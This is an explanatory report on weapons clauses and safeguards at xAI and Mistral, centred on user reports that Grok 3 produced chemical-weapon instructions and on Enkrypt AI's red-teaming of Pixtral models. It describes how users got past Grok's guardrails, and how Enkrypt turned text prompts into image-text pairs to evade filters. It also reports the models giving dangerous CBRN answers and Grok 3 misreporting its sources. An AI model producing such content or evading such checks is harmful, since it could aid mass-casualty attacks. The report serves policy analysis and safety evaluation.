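# Weapons clauses and safeguards at xAI and Mistral after the Grok 3 and Pixtral reports

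## Usage policies, model safeguards and the rules in force in early 2025

A usage policy is a contract document that sets out what an AI company's customers may not do with its service. Developers of large language models, the software underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, usually publish one. Some contain a weapons clause, a line or two that forbids weapons-related use or content. The concern is mostly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A small group that built one could kill a great many people, and a chatbot might supply some of the knowledge it lacks.

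In February 2025 users reported that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had given them detailed instructions for chemical weapons. Three months later the security firm Enkrypt AI reported that the Pixtral models from France's Mistral AI produced CBRN content far more often than rival models did. Both companies already had a weapons clause. xAI's clause still had the same wording in August 2026, so comparing the clauses alone would not show whether anything else had changed there. This section therefore starts with all the rules and safeguards in place before the two reports, which had large gaps.

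Red-teaming, or testing a model by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output, shows how often the attempts succeed but not whether the output would help anyone. The relevant measure of that is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other sources already give. A chatbot provides almost no uplift by repeating an encyclopedia entry about a banned chemical, but it might provide a good deal by correcting a beginner's mistakes over many hours. Neither xAI's clause nor Mistral's distinguishes between these cases.

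### Contract, training and filters

Three layers can stop a request for help with a weapon: a usage policy, refusal training and a filter. Users agree to the usage policy when they sign up and risk losing their accounts if they break it. In refusal training, the developer takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and trains it further, often using people's ratings of its answers, until it habitually declines certain requests. The filter is a separate program that screens requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks those it classes as dangerous.

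When someone asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, the model never receives the request if an input filter classes it as dangerous. Otherwise the model declines or answers, depending on its training, and an output filter may still block the answer. The usage policy applies only later, giving the company grounds to close the account if it learns of the exchange through a log, a complaint or an employee's review.

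*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) distinguishes acceptable use policies, which apply to users' behaviour, from model behavior policies, which apply to the behaviour of the model itself. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models trained on broad data, and "acceptable use policy" is the common industry name for a usage policy. Developers can implement a model behavior policy through refusal training, filters, or both. Klyman groups these two methods together, but they fail in different ways. A trained refusal is part of the model's parameters and stays with them wherever someone runs the model, whereas a filter stays on the servers of whoever installed it.

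Developers often match their policies on model behaviour to their usage policies. Klyman's examples include OpenAI, which reduced the amount of some content forbidden by its usage policies in GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain instructions. Meta listed the risks that refusal training was meant to reduce in Llama 2, and the list corresponds to the prohibitions in the model's licence. Anthropic measured how often Claude 3 refused harmless requests because it had wrongly classed them as violations, a problem that excessive refusal training can cause. But these were the developers' own choices. A company can publish a weapons clause without training its model to refuse the requests it prohibits, and the clause will be just as binding on the user.

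A model's training can also be stricter than its developer's usage policy. Klyman points out that many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text. Whether a model answers a request is therefore poor evidence of whether the contract allows it.

A user can therefore break a weapons clause without triggering any safeguard. The developer may never have trained the model to decline that kind of request, the filter may misjudge the request or not exist, or the model may be running on a computer the developer cannot see. The last is normal for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. Klyman notes that developers of such models have few ways to monitor how people use them, and that their licences are legally uncertain because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's parameters. Safeguards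 can fail even on a developer's own servers, as researchers have repeatedly found ways past them.

Little is known about how hard companies try to enforce their policies. An earlier version of the survey, Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* of April 2024, cites a 2023 index of ten leading developers. All ten published their usage restrictions, three disclosed how they enforced them, and two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

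The clauses arguably still do some good, because most people and companies are not bad actors, and corporate lawyers in particular will steer a business away from anything a licence forbids. Klyman presents this argument and the opposing one, that usage policies shift responsibility for risky uses from the developer to the user and are unlikely to change what the average individual does. The opposing argument looks stronger for CBRN weapons, because the person to worry about has already decided to commit a grave crime, and terms of service will not deter them. The clause can let a company remove such a person once it has found them, but finding them takes some kind of monitoring.

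### How common weapons clauses were in 2024

Klyman's survey is the best available picture of what developers forbade shortly before the period at issue. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024, went through them line by line, and recorded which of 127 kinds of prohibited use each one named. Misinformation and harassment led the list, with 26 developers each. Twenty-one named child abuse material. Only seven explicitly prohibited weapons-related content: the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. (The April 2024 version has six names, without Amazon.)

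Developers outside the seven did not necessarily permit weapons work, because Klyman recorded a prohibition only where a policy's wording nearly matched the category, and all 30 policies forbade illegal content. The low count does show that few companies thought weapons needed a separate prohibition. Mistral was one of the seven, and its policy listed 38 prohibited uses, more than that of any other developer that released its models' parameters except Stability AI and Meta.

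xAI does not appear among the 30. It turns up in a second list, of models that came with no usage policy, for Grok-1, whose parameters xAI had released under the Apache 2.0 licence. That is a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use. Mistral is on the second list as well, for its model Mixtral 8x7B, under the same licence. So the same survey records Mistral as a developer with an explicit weapons prohibition and as one that gave away a capable model with no prohibitions at all. Both entries are correct. The prohibition belonged to Mistral's own service, and people who downloaded Mixtral were not using that service.

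### The two companies and their channels

xAI develops the Grok models. In early 2025 the public could reach them through the grok.com website and a mobile app, and software developers could reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. X, the social network that used to be Twitter, offered its own version of Grok to its users. xAI and X Corp, the company that ran the network, were then still separate companies, which matters for the question of whose terms applied. The parameters of the older Grok-1 remained free to download.

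Mistral AI, a Paris company, reached its users in more ways. It ran a chatbot, Le Chat, and an API service, La Plateforme. Partners such as Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock sold access to Mistral models on their own clouds (partner-hosted models). Mistral also published the parameters of many models, including both Pixtral models, for anyone to download.

### xAI's policy of 2 January 2025

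xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on 2 January and applied to consumers, developers and businesses alike. It is short and permissive in tone. "You are free to use our Service as you see fit," xAI told its users, provided that they were good humans, obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected the company's guardrails. Three groups of examples follow, and the weapons clause is in the second, under the instruction not to harm people or property. Users must not use the service or its outputs to "Develop bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction".

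The clause applies to developing a weapon, which means taking practical steps such as acquiring materials, working out a design, building or testing. Someone who uses Grok to help with that work plainly breaks the rule. The clause does not plainly cover asking for information, which is what a chatbot supplies. On an ordinary reading, someone who asks a question about a chemical weapon and reads the reply has not developed one. They may be a student, a novelist or a journalist, or may only want to find out what the chatbot will do.

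The policy can be read more widely, but the arguments for doing so all depend on what the user intends or goes on to do, and a company that has only the text of a conversation can rarely establish either. xAI introduced the list with the words "things like", so the examples do not exhaust the prohibition. Other lines forbid users to promote or engage in illegal activities, or to critically harm human life or promote such harm. A person who means to build a weapon and asks for instructions has arguably taken the first step in developing it. The same policy also contains a rule about content itself. It forbids "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", which a user breaks simply by producing the picture, but it has no comparable rule against producing instructions for a weapon.

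The clause also covers only some weapons. It names biological and chemical weapons, and "weapons of mass destruction" surely includes nuclear weapons and, as usually understood, radiological ones. It does not cover guns and ordinary explosives, so only the general rules about law and harm apply to them.

In its third group of examples, xAI told users not to circumvent safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had the company's "official blessing". This restricted outside testers, but it applied only where there was a safeguard to circumvent. If a user asked a dangerous question in plain words and Grok answered it, the user could obtain hazardous instructions without breaking this rule or, on the narrow reading, the weapons clause.

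A user who breached the policy faced only action against their account, up to suspension or termination. xAI committed to reporting suspected child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports, but made no similar commitment for weapons. The policy also did not commit xAI to making Grok refuse anything. Commitments about the model's behaviour belong in a safety framework, which is a developer's published plan for measuring and limiting severe risks. xAI's first draft of one dates from February 2025.

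### xAI's consumer terms and the Grok inside X

Individual users of Grok also agreed to a longer contract, the consumer terms. The 2 January 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) bans "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" and gives examples such as critically harming human life, violating copyright or privacy, sexualising children, hacking, fraud and spam, but does not mention weapons. The 14 February version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force when the Grok 3 reports appeared, has practically the same list and also omits weapons. Both versions required users to comply with the usage policy, so its weapons clause was part of the agreement, but users who read only the terms would not have seen it.

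The February version contains two new statements about safeguards. In a passage about the minimum age of users, xAI wrote that it had "taken measures to limit undesirable training data and outputs". It also reserved the right to analyse users' activity with automated systems for safety and compliance, and to let a limited number of staff review conversations, for instance to investigate possible misuse. These lines permitted monitoring, but they do not show whether a filter for weapons content was running, what it screened for, or whether it blocked anything. The January terms allowed xAI to use people's content to enforce the terms and keep the service safe, but did not mention automated analysis. They also described an "Unhinged Mode", in which xAI intended Grok's replies to be offensive. xAI did not state there whether the mode relaxed anything besides Grok's tone.

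In January, xAI told people who reached its service through an X account that they "must also agree" to X's terms, which suggests that both contracts applied to Grok inside X. In February, xAI wrote that X's own version of Grok was "not covered by these Terms". People who used that version had to accept X's terms of service.

It is unclear whether xAI's weapons clause still applied to people using Grok on X. The usage policy covered "anyone using our Service", a term defined in the terms of service. The February terms define it broadly, as Grok and xAI's other services for individuals, but then exclude Grok on X. The policy could be read as covering Grok everywhere, based on the definition, or everywhere except X, based on the exclusion. The exclusion is more specific and probably the better guide. If so, from 14 February 2025 people using Grok in the app agreed to the weapons clause, but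 people using it on X did not. A refusal trained into the model's parameters works the same way whichever contract applies.

API customers were under a third contract, xAI's enterprise terms, but the usage policy expressly includes developers and businesses, so the same weapons clause applied to them.

### Mistral's terms of February 2025

Mistral's rules before the Pixtral report are in the usage policy at the end of Mistral AI's *Conditions Générales de Service* (2025), a French document in force from 6 February 2025. Users may not generate content related to activities that carry a high risk of physical harm, such as weapons development, the military and warfare, and the running of critical energy, transport and water infrastructure. The English text of Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* of November 2025 has the matching phrase "weapons development, military and warfare".

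It is not quite certain that this was the exact text in May 2025. Mistral AI had reserved the right to update its usage policy at any time, and no version dated May is known. The next dated version, in Polish, is from 15 September 2025 (Mistral AI's *Warunki świadczenia usług* (2025)). But the February wording is the latest before the Pixtral report, and the weapons line reads the same in November, so it very likely applied in between.

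The heading of Mistral's usage policy gives the date as 6 February 2024, but the rest of the document gives the year as 2025. The 2024 date looks like a mistake, because Mistral had no separate usage policy when Klyman catalogued its restrictions in April 2024. The restrictions were then in the terms of use and in a moderation policy for Le Chat.

On paper, Mistral's clause was considerably wider and stricter than xAI's because it covered content, while xAI's covered conduct. A user who asked Le Chat for instructions for a chemical weapon and got them would have generated content related to weapons development, whatever they meant to do with it.

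Mistral's clause is also blunter, as it does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and treats a hunting rifle and a nerve agent alike. Read literally, "content related to warfare" would include a school essay on the Battle of Verdun. The heading above it, on illegal activities, may limit the clause to unlawful uses, but that fits poorly with the examples, since an essay and an army contract are both legal. Klyman records that OpenAI reportedly deleted the words "military and warfare" from its own policy in January 2024 to make partnerships with armed forces easier, while Mistral kept the equivalent phrase. A rule this broad cannot be enforced to the letter, so the company has to decide case by case what to prohibit.

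Mistral AI said more about its safeguards than xAI did. It ran output filters on some services but let customers disable them, in which case the customer became solely responsible for whatever the model produced. This fits the opening principles of its usage policy, where Mistral wrote that technology should be as neutral as possible and that it would minimise the risk of abuse while trusting users to choose controls that suited their needs. Mistral also reserved the right to moderate La Plateforme and Le Chat by automated means. On La Plateforme, paying customers with a legitimate reason could request "Zero Data Retention", under which Mistral kept prompts and answers only while generating a reply. This is good for privacy, but it leaves no prompts or answers to examine if someone later suspects misuse.

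The penalties were suspension or closure of the account and, where appropriate, a report to the authorities. Mistral expressly mentioned such reports for illegal activities, the heading that includes the weapons clause.

Mistral's terms gave outside testers no protection. They forbade users to get around the security or moderation mechanisms, or to run vulnerability tests, penetration tests "or similar", with no exception even for an official red team. Mistral was not unusual. Klyman cites research on seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one. Most people learn what a model will do from outside red-teaming, so a strict usage policy can hide failures in the safeguards meant to support it.

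### The Pixtral licences

The usage policy covered services on Mistral's own platform. Pixtral was available in other places, and there the rules were different.

Mistral AI released Pixtral 12B, a fairly small model that accepts both images and text, on 17 September 2024. It has 12 billion parameters plus a component for reading images. Mistral AI's *Announcing Pixtral 12B* (2024) offered it in Le Chat, through La Plateforme, and as a download under Apache 2.0, which has no weapons clause or other restriction on use. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Pixtral-12B-2409*, the technical description that accompanies the files, says, "The Pixtral model does not have any moderation mechanisms." The company hoped to work with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails, so that people could use it where they needed moderated outputs.

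That sentence could mean that no filter came with the files, that Mistral had done little refusal training, or both. The remark about making the model itself respect guardrails suggests that the missing safeguards included training. Either way, someone who used Pixtral 12B in Le Chat had agreed to a broad weapons clause, and Mistral could moderate the conversation. Someone who downloaded the same model had to share contact information on the hosting site, but no weapons clause or filter applied after that, and Mistral had no way to know what they asked.

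Pixtral Large followed on 18 November 2024, ten times the size at 124 billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Pixtral Large* (2024) announced the model under two licences, one for research and education and one for commercial purposes, and said it was also available through Mistral's API. The research licence is much stricter than Apache 2.0, but its added restrictions concern commercial use. Mistral AI allowed use of the model and its outputs only for personal, scientific or academic research with no link to commercial activity. An employee who used it for daily tasks at work would be in breach, and Mistral could end the licence and require the deletion of every copy.

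Mistral's research licence does not mention weapons or incorporate the usage policy. Someone with a dangerous private project and no plan to sell anything could claim to be doing personal research. Criminal law would still apply to them, but the licence would add no weapons restriction of its own. Businesses had to ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which the company granted at its discretion, and the research licence does not indicate whether those agreements contained a weapons clause.

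### Models on partners' clouds

A separate, undated contract, Mistral AI's *Terms of service* for cloud usage, covers customers who use Mistral's models through partner clouds. It states that the company's terms of use, API terms and Le Chat terms do not apply to them. It instead lists obligations, including one not to use the models for illegal purposes or to harm third parties. The list does not mention weapons. Customers may deactivate Mistral's filters, but responsibility then passes to them, as it does on Mistral's own platform.

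The larger difference is that Mistral could not watch for weapons requests on these cloud services even if it wanted to. It assured customers that it had no access to their infrastructure or data, except where they let it in to fix a technical problem. This is a selling point for a bank or a hospital. Mistral could require the cloud company to suspend a customer who broke the terms, but it would have to hear of the breach from somebody else.

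Amazon offers Pixtral Large in this way on Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models. AWS's *Pixtral Large* page refers customers to separate licence agreements for the terms of use, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that a model may come with its seller's own agreement on top of Amazon's service terms. A company like Amazon therefore has to apply both its own rules and those of every developer whose models it carries, and the developers' rules differ widely. Klyman doubted that cloud companies had the expertise to enforce rules stricter than their own. Tools for doing so existed, such as filters for particular categories of requests and answers, but as of 2024 Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies were using them for this purpose.

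## February 2025: the Grok 3 chemical-weapons reports and xAI's first response

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, three days after its new consumer terms took effect. Musk had promised that Grok would give people unfiltered answers, as Fortune (2025) recalled a week later. By then users on X were reporting that the model would explain how to make chemical weapons.

xAI had only just written its first safety plans. Its draft safety framework has a version dated 10 February, a week before the release, and a slightly longer one dated 20 February. The draft covered only future models, so it did not apply to Grok 3. xAI published very little about Grok 3 itself. "On safety we are totally in the dark," wrote Zvi Mowshowitz, the author of a newsletter on AI, in *Grok Grok* (2025). He noted that the launch came with a blog post but no model card, the document in which developers usually describe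 a model's safety tests.

### What users reported

The best-known reports came from Linus Ekenstam. The technology news site VentureBeat describes him as the cofounder of a sales-software company and a self-described "AI evangelist". He wrote that Grok was giving him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" for chemical weapons of mass destruction, with a full list of suppliers. He said the compound could kill millions. In a separate post on 24 February, he wrote that Grok had also drawn up plans to assassinate Musk and other prominent people.

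*'Turn it off'* (Daily Dot, 2025) collected similar posts. On 22 February, one user described a conversation that moved from illegal drugs to nerve gas and then to a chemical weapon that Grok had supposedly invented. Another got round Grok's safeguards and obtained a guide to petrol bombs, and others received information on 3D-printed guns. In January, before Grok 3's release, X users had pointed out that Grok would explain how to make homemade explosives and link to shops that sold the ingredients.

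Users published evidence for much less than they claimed. Ekenstam's main exhibit was a screenshot of Grok's advice on making a toxin. Werner, in *Elon's Grok 3 now builds chemical weapons for you…* (2025), a developer's blog post that mostly retells press coverage, describes the image as redacted and the toxin as undisclosed. Ekenstam's word is the only evidence for the hundreds of pages and the list of suppliers. The Daily Dot quoted from the part of the nerve gas conversation about drugs, but had only the user's description of the part about chemical weapons.

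Ekenstam was surely right to redact the screenshot, since the full text might have helped someone make a chemical weapon. But the redaction also kept readers from judging what Grok had told him.

It is also unclear which rules applied to him, because the coverage does not show whether he used Grok 3 inside X, where xAI's weapons clause probably did not apply, or on Grok's own website. Even if he used the website, he may not have broken the clause, since he was apparently only asking questions.

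### xAI's patch

In a video, Ekenstam said that he and about nine other people had been trying to reach the xAI team to ask it to take some things down or temporarily turn off the model. The user who had written about nerve gas also complained that the Grok team would not listen to messages.

Ekenstam later updated his thread to say that xAI had been "very responsive" and had added guardrails. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that the initial triggers now seemed to work, though it was "still possible to work around some of it". In Werner's retelling, the information had become "a lot harder" to get out. Within days, xAI was apparently blocking requests like Ekenstam's first ones, though some variations still got through.

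All of this comes from Ekenstam. xAI's comment in the press that week was about a different problem, an instruction in Grok's system prompt (the text that a company places ahead of every conversation) to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed a new employee who had made the change without asking for confirmation, and xAI soon reversed it. VentureBeat quotes nobody from the company on chemical weapons.

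The system-prompt affair suggests how xAI could have made the weapons patch so quickly. The company could change what Grok told people without retraining it, and by Babuschkin's account a single employee could do so unchecked. The patch may have been another line in the system prompt, a new filter, or a round of refusal training. Ekenstam's word "triggers" fits a filter that reacts to certain words or topics, but he was an outsider and was guessing.

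Mowshowitz gave xAI some credit for patching. The company ran Grok 3 on its own servers, so it could fix the model for everyone at once or, in an emergency, withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Mowshowitz still found the pattern worrying, because the public had access to the model before the fix and because its safeguards had failed so easily, including, he wrote, on nuclear weapons.

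xAI later presented this way of working as a strength. In its framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it monitored the public's interactions with Grok on X and responded rapidly to risks that appeared there. That can work for faults that people complain about in public. Someone who seriously wanted a chemical weapon would not post a screenshot and tag the company.

### What an unchecked answer can prove

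The Daily Dot, VentureBeat and Werner do not mention any chemist checking Grok's output. Ekenstam's background is in software, and nothing in the coverage suggests he could have checked it himself.

Accounts of the incident soon omitted this doubt. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists articles from 28 February to 5 March 2025. An AI system wrote the entry's text, which does not represent the OECD's official views. The text presents the detailed instructions as fact, and its notes on individual articles class the harm as realised, although the only event it describes is that Grok generated the instructions.

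If a model answers an open request for a weapon of mass destruction with pages of apparent instructions, its refusal training and any filters have failed, even if the chemistry is unchecked or wrong. Several users reported such answers from Grok 3, and xAI then apparently changed something, so it is fairly safe to believe that the safeguards failed.

The reported Grok 3 output is very weak evidence of uplift. Language models can produce fluent, specific text that is wrong, and hundreds of pages may contain hundreds of errors. According to a reader's comment on *Grok Grok*, a user asked Grok 3 to fact-check Musk's last 1,000 posts and was told that more than half were false or misleading. The comment says Grok 3's activity record showed that it had not accessed anything on X and had drawn on unrelated articles. A list of chemical suppliers could be made up in the same way.

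To find out, a chemist would first have to read the full answers for errors and missing steps. Then someone would have to compare people who had Grok with similar people who had only a search engine. The comparison is slow and expensive, but the reading is quick and cheap, and xAI was well placed to arrange it because its terms allowed staff to review conversations for misuse.

The strongest case for alarm holds even if the chemistry was wrong. xAI released a model that would try to help with a chemical weapon, and it published no evidence that it knew how good the help was. If the instructions were useless, it was Grok's lack of knowledge that protected people, and developers work hard to make each new model more knowledgeable.

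A chatbot can also help without revealing any secret, by collecting scattered facts, putting them in order and answering follow-up questions. *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes an expert who made a similar point about a later Grok in 2026. In the expert's view, its answers demystified laboratory work for people who had assumed they needed special facilities, which "widens the pool of potential users of chemical agents" and makes those users less likely to be caught.

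Wrong answers may also be dangerous. *Experts Warn of Chatbot Cunning in Biological Weapon Tests* (2026) reports the view that even partly inaccurate information could be catastrophic in the hands of a determined person. Such a person might correct the mistakes by trial and error, or injure people nearby in a failed attempt.

Some people on X replied that the information would have spread anyway. James Milnes, a former CBRN specialist at Britain's Ministry of Defence and NATO, made a better version of this argument to the British broadcaster LBC in 2026, speaking about a later version of Grok. He said that most of the relevant knowledge has been public for years and that the main obstacles are still a person's motives, supplies and practical skill. In his view, AI might help someone learn faster but "does not replace real capability". In *Experts Warn of Chatbot Cunning in Biological Weapon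 Tests*, Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic likewise distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act. Scientists cited there said the physical work is hard even for legitimate researchers. They were talking about biological weapons, but making a chemical weapon also requires the right materials and skills.

Milnes accepts that AI can speed up learning, and the RUSI expert does not claim that it removes every obstacle. They disagree about how much the help matters, which depends on the quality of the answers. The 2026 experts were discussing later versions of Grok, so their judgements do not show how good Grok 3's answers were. The February reports are strong evidence that xAI's safeguards were poor, but they do little to show that anyone came closer to having a weapon.

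### The draft safety framework

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) is eight pages long and deals with malicious use and with loss of control, the risk that an AI system escapes its developer's direction. Its approach to weapons is broader than that of the usage policy. xAI planned "heightened safeguards" for requests that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence, terrorism, or the use, development or spread of weapons of mass destruction. One of its examples was a request for step-by-step instructions for mass violence. Ekenstam's chemical-weapons requests, as he described them, would plainly have qualified, whereas under the weapons clause their status was doubtful.

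Within this wide category, xAI concentrated on what it called "catastrophic malicious use events", meaning attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, that threatened more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The threshold concerns foreseeable risk rather than the actual toll, so a request for help with an attack like the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway might well count, even though that attack killed fewer than twenty people.

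Both versions of the draft would let Grok answer dangerous requests from a few vetted users, such as outside safety auditors. In the 20 February file, xAI added another exception for information "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". This makes some sense, since repeating an encyclopedia gives a user little uplift. But xAI did not define "readily and easily" or say whether the test applied to each fact or to the whole answer. A user may find a piece of equipment, a supplier and a textbook reaction through separate searches without finding a plan that connects them. Grok or a filter would have to decide within seconds whether the exception applied.

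The new exception resembles the argument that people on X used a few days later to defend Grok. The exception was probably not a reply to Ekenstam, because the file's date is earlier than those of the dated posts.

The draft's numbers come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. xAI wrote each threshold as "X%" with an example in brackets and left the actual figure to a future version.

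| Benchmark | What it tests | Example threshold | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology laboratory skills | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%; best language model 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological hazards | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Repairing altered biology procedures | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a biology procedure | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
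| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | Leading model 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge related to hacking | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

xAI would count its safeguards as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within these thresholds, so a low score was good. Every example threshold is lower than the score listed beside it. GPT-4, from 2023, was already over both of the limits for which xAI gave its score. A leading model of 2025 could hardly have scored under 65% on WMDP-Bio unless it declined many of the questions or its developer had removed the knowledge. The result would therefore depend heavily on whether xAI tested Grok with its safeguards on and whether it counted a refusal as a wrong answer. xAI specified neither in the draft, writing only that such benchmarks could measure both a model's capability and its resistance to misuse.

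The larger gap is the lack of a chemistry test, since four of the six tests are about biology and the other two are about hacking. WMDP has a section on chemical security, which xAI mentioned when it described the benchmark, but the draft gives no example threshold for it, or for nuclear or radiological weapons. A future Grok could have met all six thresholds and still produced chemical-weapons instructions like those users reported that month.

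xAI named three safeguards that it might use:

- Refusal training.
- Circuit breakers, which work on the patterns of activity inside a model. The developer identifies the patterns that lead to hazardous output and trains the model so that they break down before the output is complete.
- Input and output filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

xAI also promised tests by internal and outside red teams, and considered paying bounties to people who found weaknesses. It might keep the full version of a future Grok for trusted parties, partners and government agencies. In an emergency, it would notify the police, cut off the accounts involved and temporarily shut the system down if necessary.

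Most of this is tentative, worded with "may" and "could", and xAI left itself room to release a model that failed a benchmark if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. In one firmer sentence, xAI wrote in the present tense, "We train Grok to robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse. But at the start of the draft it had defined "Grok" as shorthand for future systems "not currently in development", so the sentence did not describe the Grok that people were using. Read literally, the definition also excluded any successor to Grok 3 that xAI had already started to build.

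xAI thus did not break its draft framework in February 2025, whatever Grok 3 told Ekenstam. The draft is damaging in another way. A week before the release, the company had written that AI without safeguards could make chemical weapons easier to develop, and had listed refusal training and filters among the remedies. It then released a model in which neither seems to have worked well on that very subject.

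xAI had promised to update its February draft safety framework within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, cited the watchdog group The Midas Project in reporting that the company had missed the 10 May deadline. xAI published the updated framework in August. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the February draft as never implemented.

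### The consumer terms of 7 April 2025

On 7 April, xAI changed its consumer terms for the first time since the reports. It added the words "including pro-terrorist activities" to the February version's ban on "critically harming or promoting critically harming human life". It did not add a line on chemical, biological or any other weapons.

The added wording probably changed little for weapons. The existing wording already covered anyone who used Grok to prepare a chemical attack, with or without a terrorist motive, because that person was harming human life or promoting such harm. The addition may make it easier to close the account of someone who spreads terrorist propaganda without calling for any particular killing. It does not address the case the February reports raised, in which a user with no violent purpose asks for chemical-weapon instructions and gets them.

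The same revision also made changes unrelated to weapons. xAI banned access by bots and distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. It rewrote a warning to parents, told Australians how to report child safety issues to their national regulator, and moved the default place for arbitration hearings from Santa Clara County to Palo Alto. The terms still did not cover the version of Grok inside X.

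The April terms took effect six weeks after Ekenstam's posts, but the timing does not show that the posts caused the change. xAI was revising these terms every six to nine weeks, with versions taking effect on 2 January, 14 February, 7 April and 9 June, so a new version was due in early April anyway. The wording is also weak evidence against a connection, because a lawyer responding to a scandal about chemical weapons would most likely have added a line about them.

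## May 2025: Enkrypt AI's tests of Mistral's Pixtral models

The evidence against Mistral's models came from a planned, scored test, rather than from individual users' posts as it had with Grok 3. On 8 May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells security software for AI systems, reported that two Pixtral models had produced harmful output on 68% of its test prompts. It also reported that they produced CBRN content 18 to 40 times as often as models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

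Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers CBRN weapons and the sexual exploitation of children. Enkrypt reported that the Pixtral models gave harmful responses about child exploitation at 60 times the rate of their rivals. These results drew the more alarming headlines, and Mistral's reply addressed only them.

### How Enkrypt tested the models

Enkrypt tested Pixtral-12B through Mistral's own platform and the much larger Pixtral-Large (version 25.02) through Amazon Bedrock. Mistral's usage policy, which bans content related to weapons development, applied on its platform but not on Bedrock. For comparison, Enkrypt also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude, though the report is inconsistent about which version of Claude.

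The test had 200 prompts on CBRN weapons and 500 on child exploitation. Enkrypt meant the CBRN prompts to resemble questions a real person might ask, on subjects where a careless answer could be dangerous. It then turned each prompt into a combination of text and image to get past filters that look for dangerous words in typed text. The models answered only in text.

People helped judge the answers. Enkrypt AI writes that its evaluators considered each answer's quality, relevance and any "potential policy violations", then calculated an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a "sensitive or unsafe" response. "Sensitive" is a low threshold for counting an attack as successful. The company does not give the number of evaluators, their scientific training, how often they disagreed, or whose policy they had in mind.

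For Enkrypt's next CBRN study, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) had two raters classify every answer, settled their disagreements by arbitration, and published a measure of how well the raters agreed (0.87, where 1 would be perfect). The May report describes no similar process and gives no measure of agreement.

Enkrypt also does not say whether any filter was running on Mistral's platform or on Bedrock, or whether it gave the models a system prompt. A system prompt could have mattered on Bedrock, since AWS advertised Pixtral Large's "strong system prompt adherence", and a customer could presumably have used one to tell the model to decline weapons questions. The results therefore apply to the models as Enkrypt set them up.

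It is also unclear how many times Enkrypt tried each prompt, which can greatly change a score. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time someone asks. A tester who asks once will nearly always record a refusal, but one who asks 392 times (the number in one study they examined) and counts a single harmful answer as a success will succeed about 98% of the time. If Enkrypt treated all the models alike, the comparison between them would be less affected than the raw rates, but it does not state whether it did.

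Enkrypt published one example on each subject, with the models' answers partly blacked out, but did not release the full set of prompts or the full answers. As with Ekenstam's redacted screenshot, this was a reasonable precaution, but it means that nobody outside the company can repeat the test or check how the evaluators scored the answers. Kumar and colleagues also withheld their prompts, but they showed their findings to the affected developers before publishing. Enkrypt's May report does not mention doing so, and Mistral promised on the day of publication to examine the results, which suggests that it had not yet studied them.

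### The CBRN results

Enkrypt reports an overall rate of 68% across both subjects and both Pixtral models, and a rate of 90% for CBRN alone. If both figures are averages over the two models, the child-exploitation rate must have been below 68%, so the weapons result was worse in absolute terms, even though its ratio was smaller.

The 90% figure is the only CBRN rate in the written text, and the rates for the individual models appear in bar charts. Enkrypt refers to "the model", in the singular, when it introduces the figure, so it could be an average for both Pixtral models or the rate for one of them.

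It is unclear which subjects the 90% figure covers. Enkrypt lists chemistry, biology, radiological materials and nuclear science when explaining its method, but describes the queries behind the figure as being about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The second description may be a careless sentence left over from another report, but it leaves unclear how Pixtral did on nuclear or radiological questions.

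The ratios are harder still to pin down, because Enkrypt states the comparison in four ways:

| Place in the report | Pixtral models | Rivals named | CBRN ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of key comparisons | Both | GPT-4o and "Claude" | 40 |
| Caption of the summary chart | Both | GPT-4o (written "gpt-4.0") and Claude 3 Sonnet | 40 |
| Introductory essay | Both | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 to 40 |
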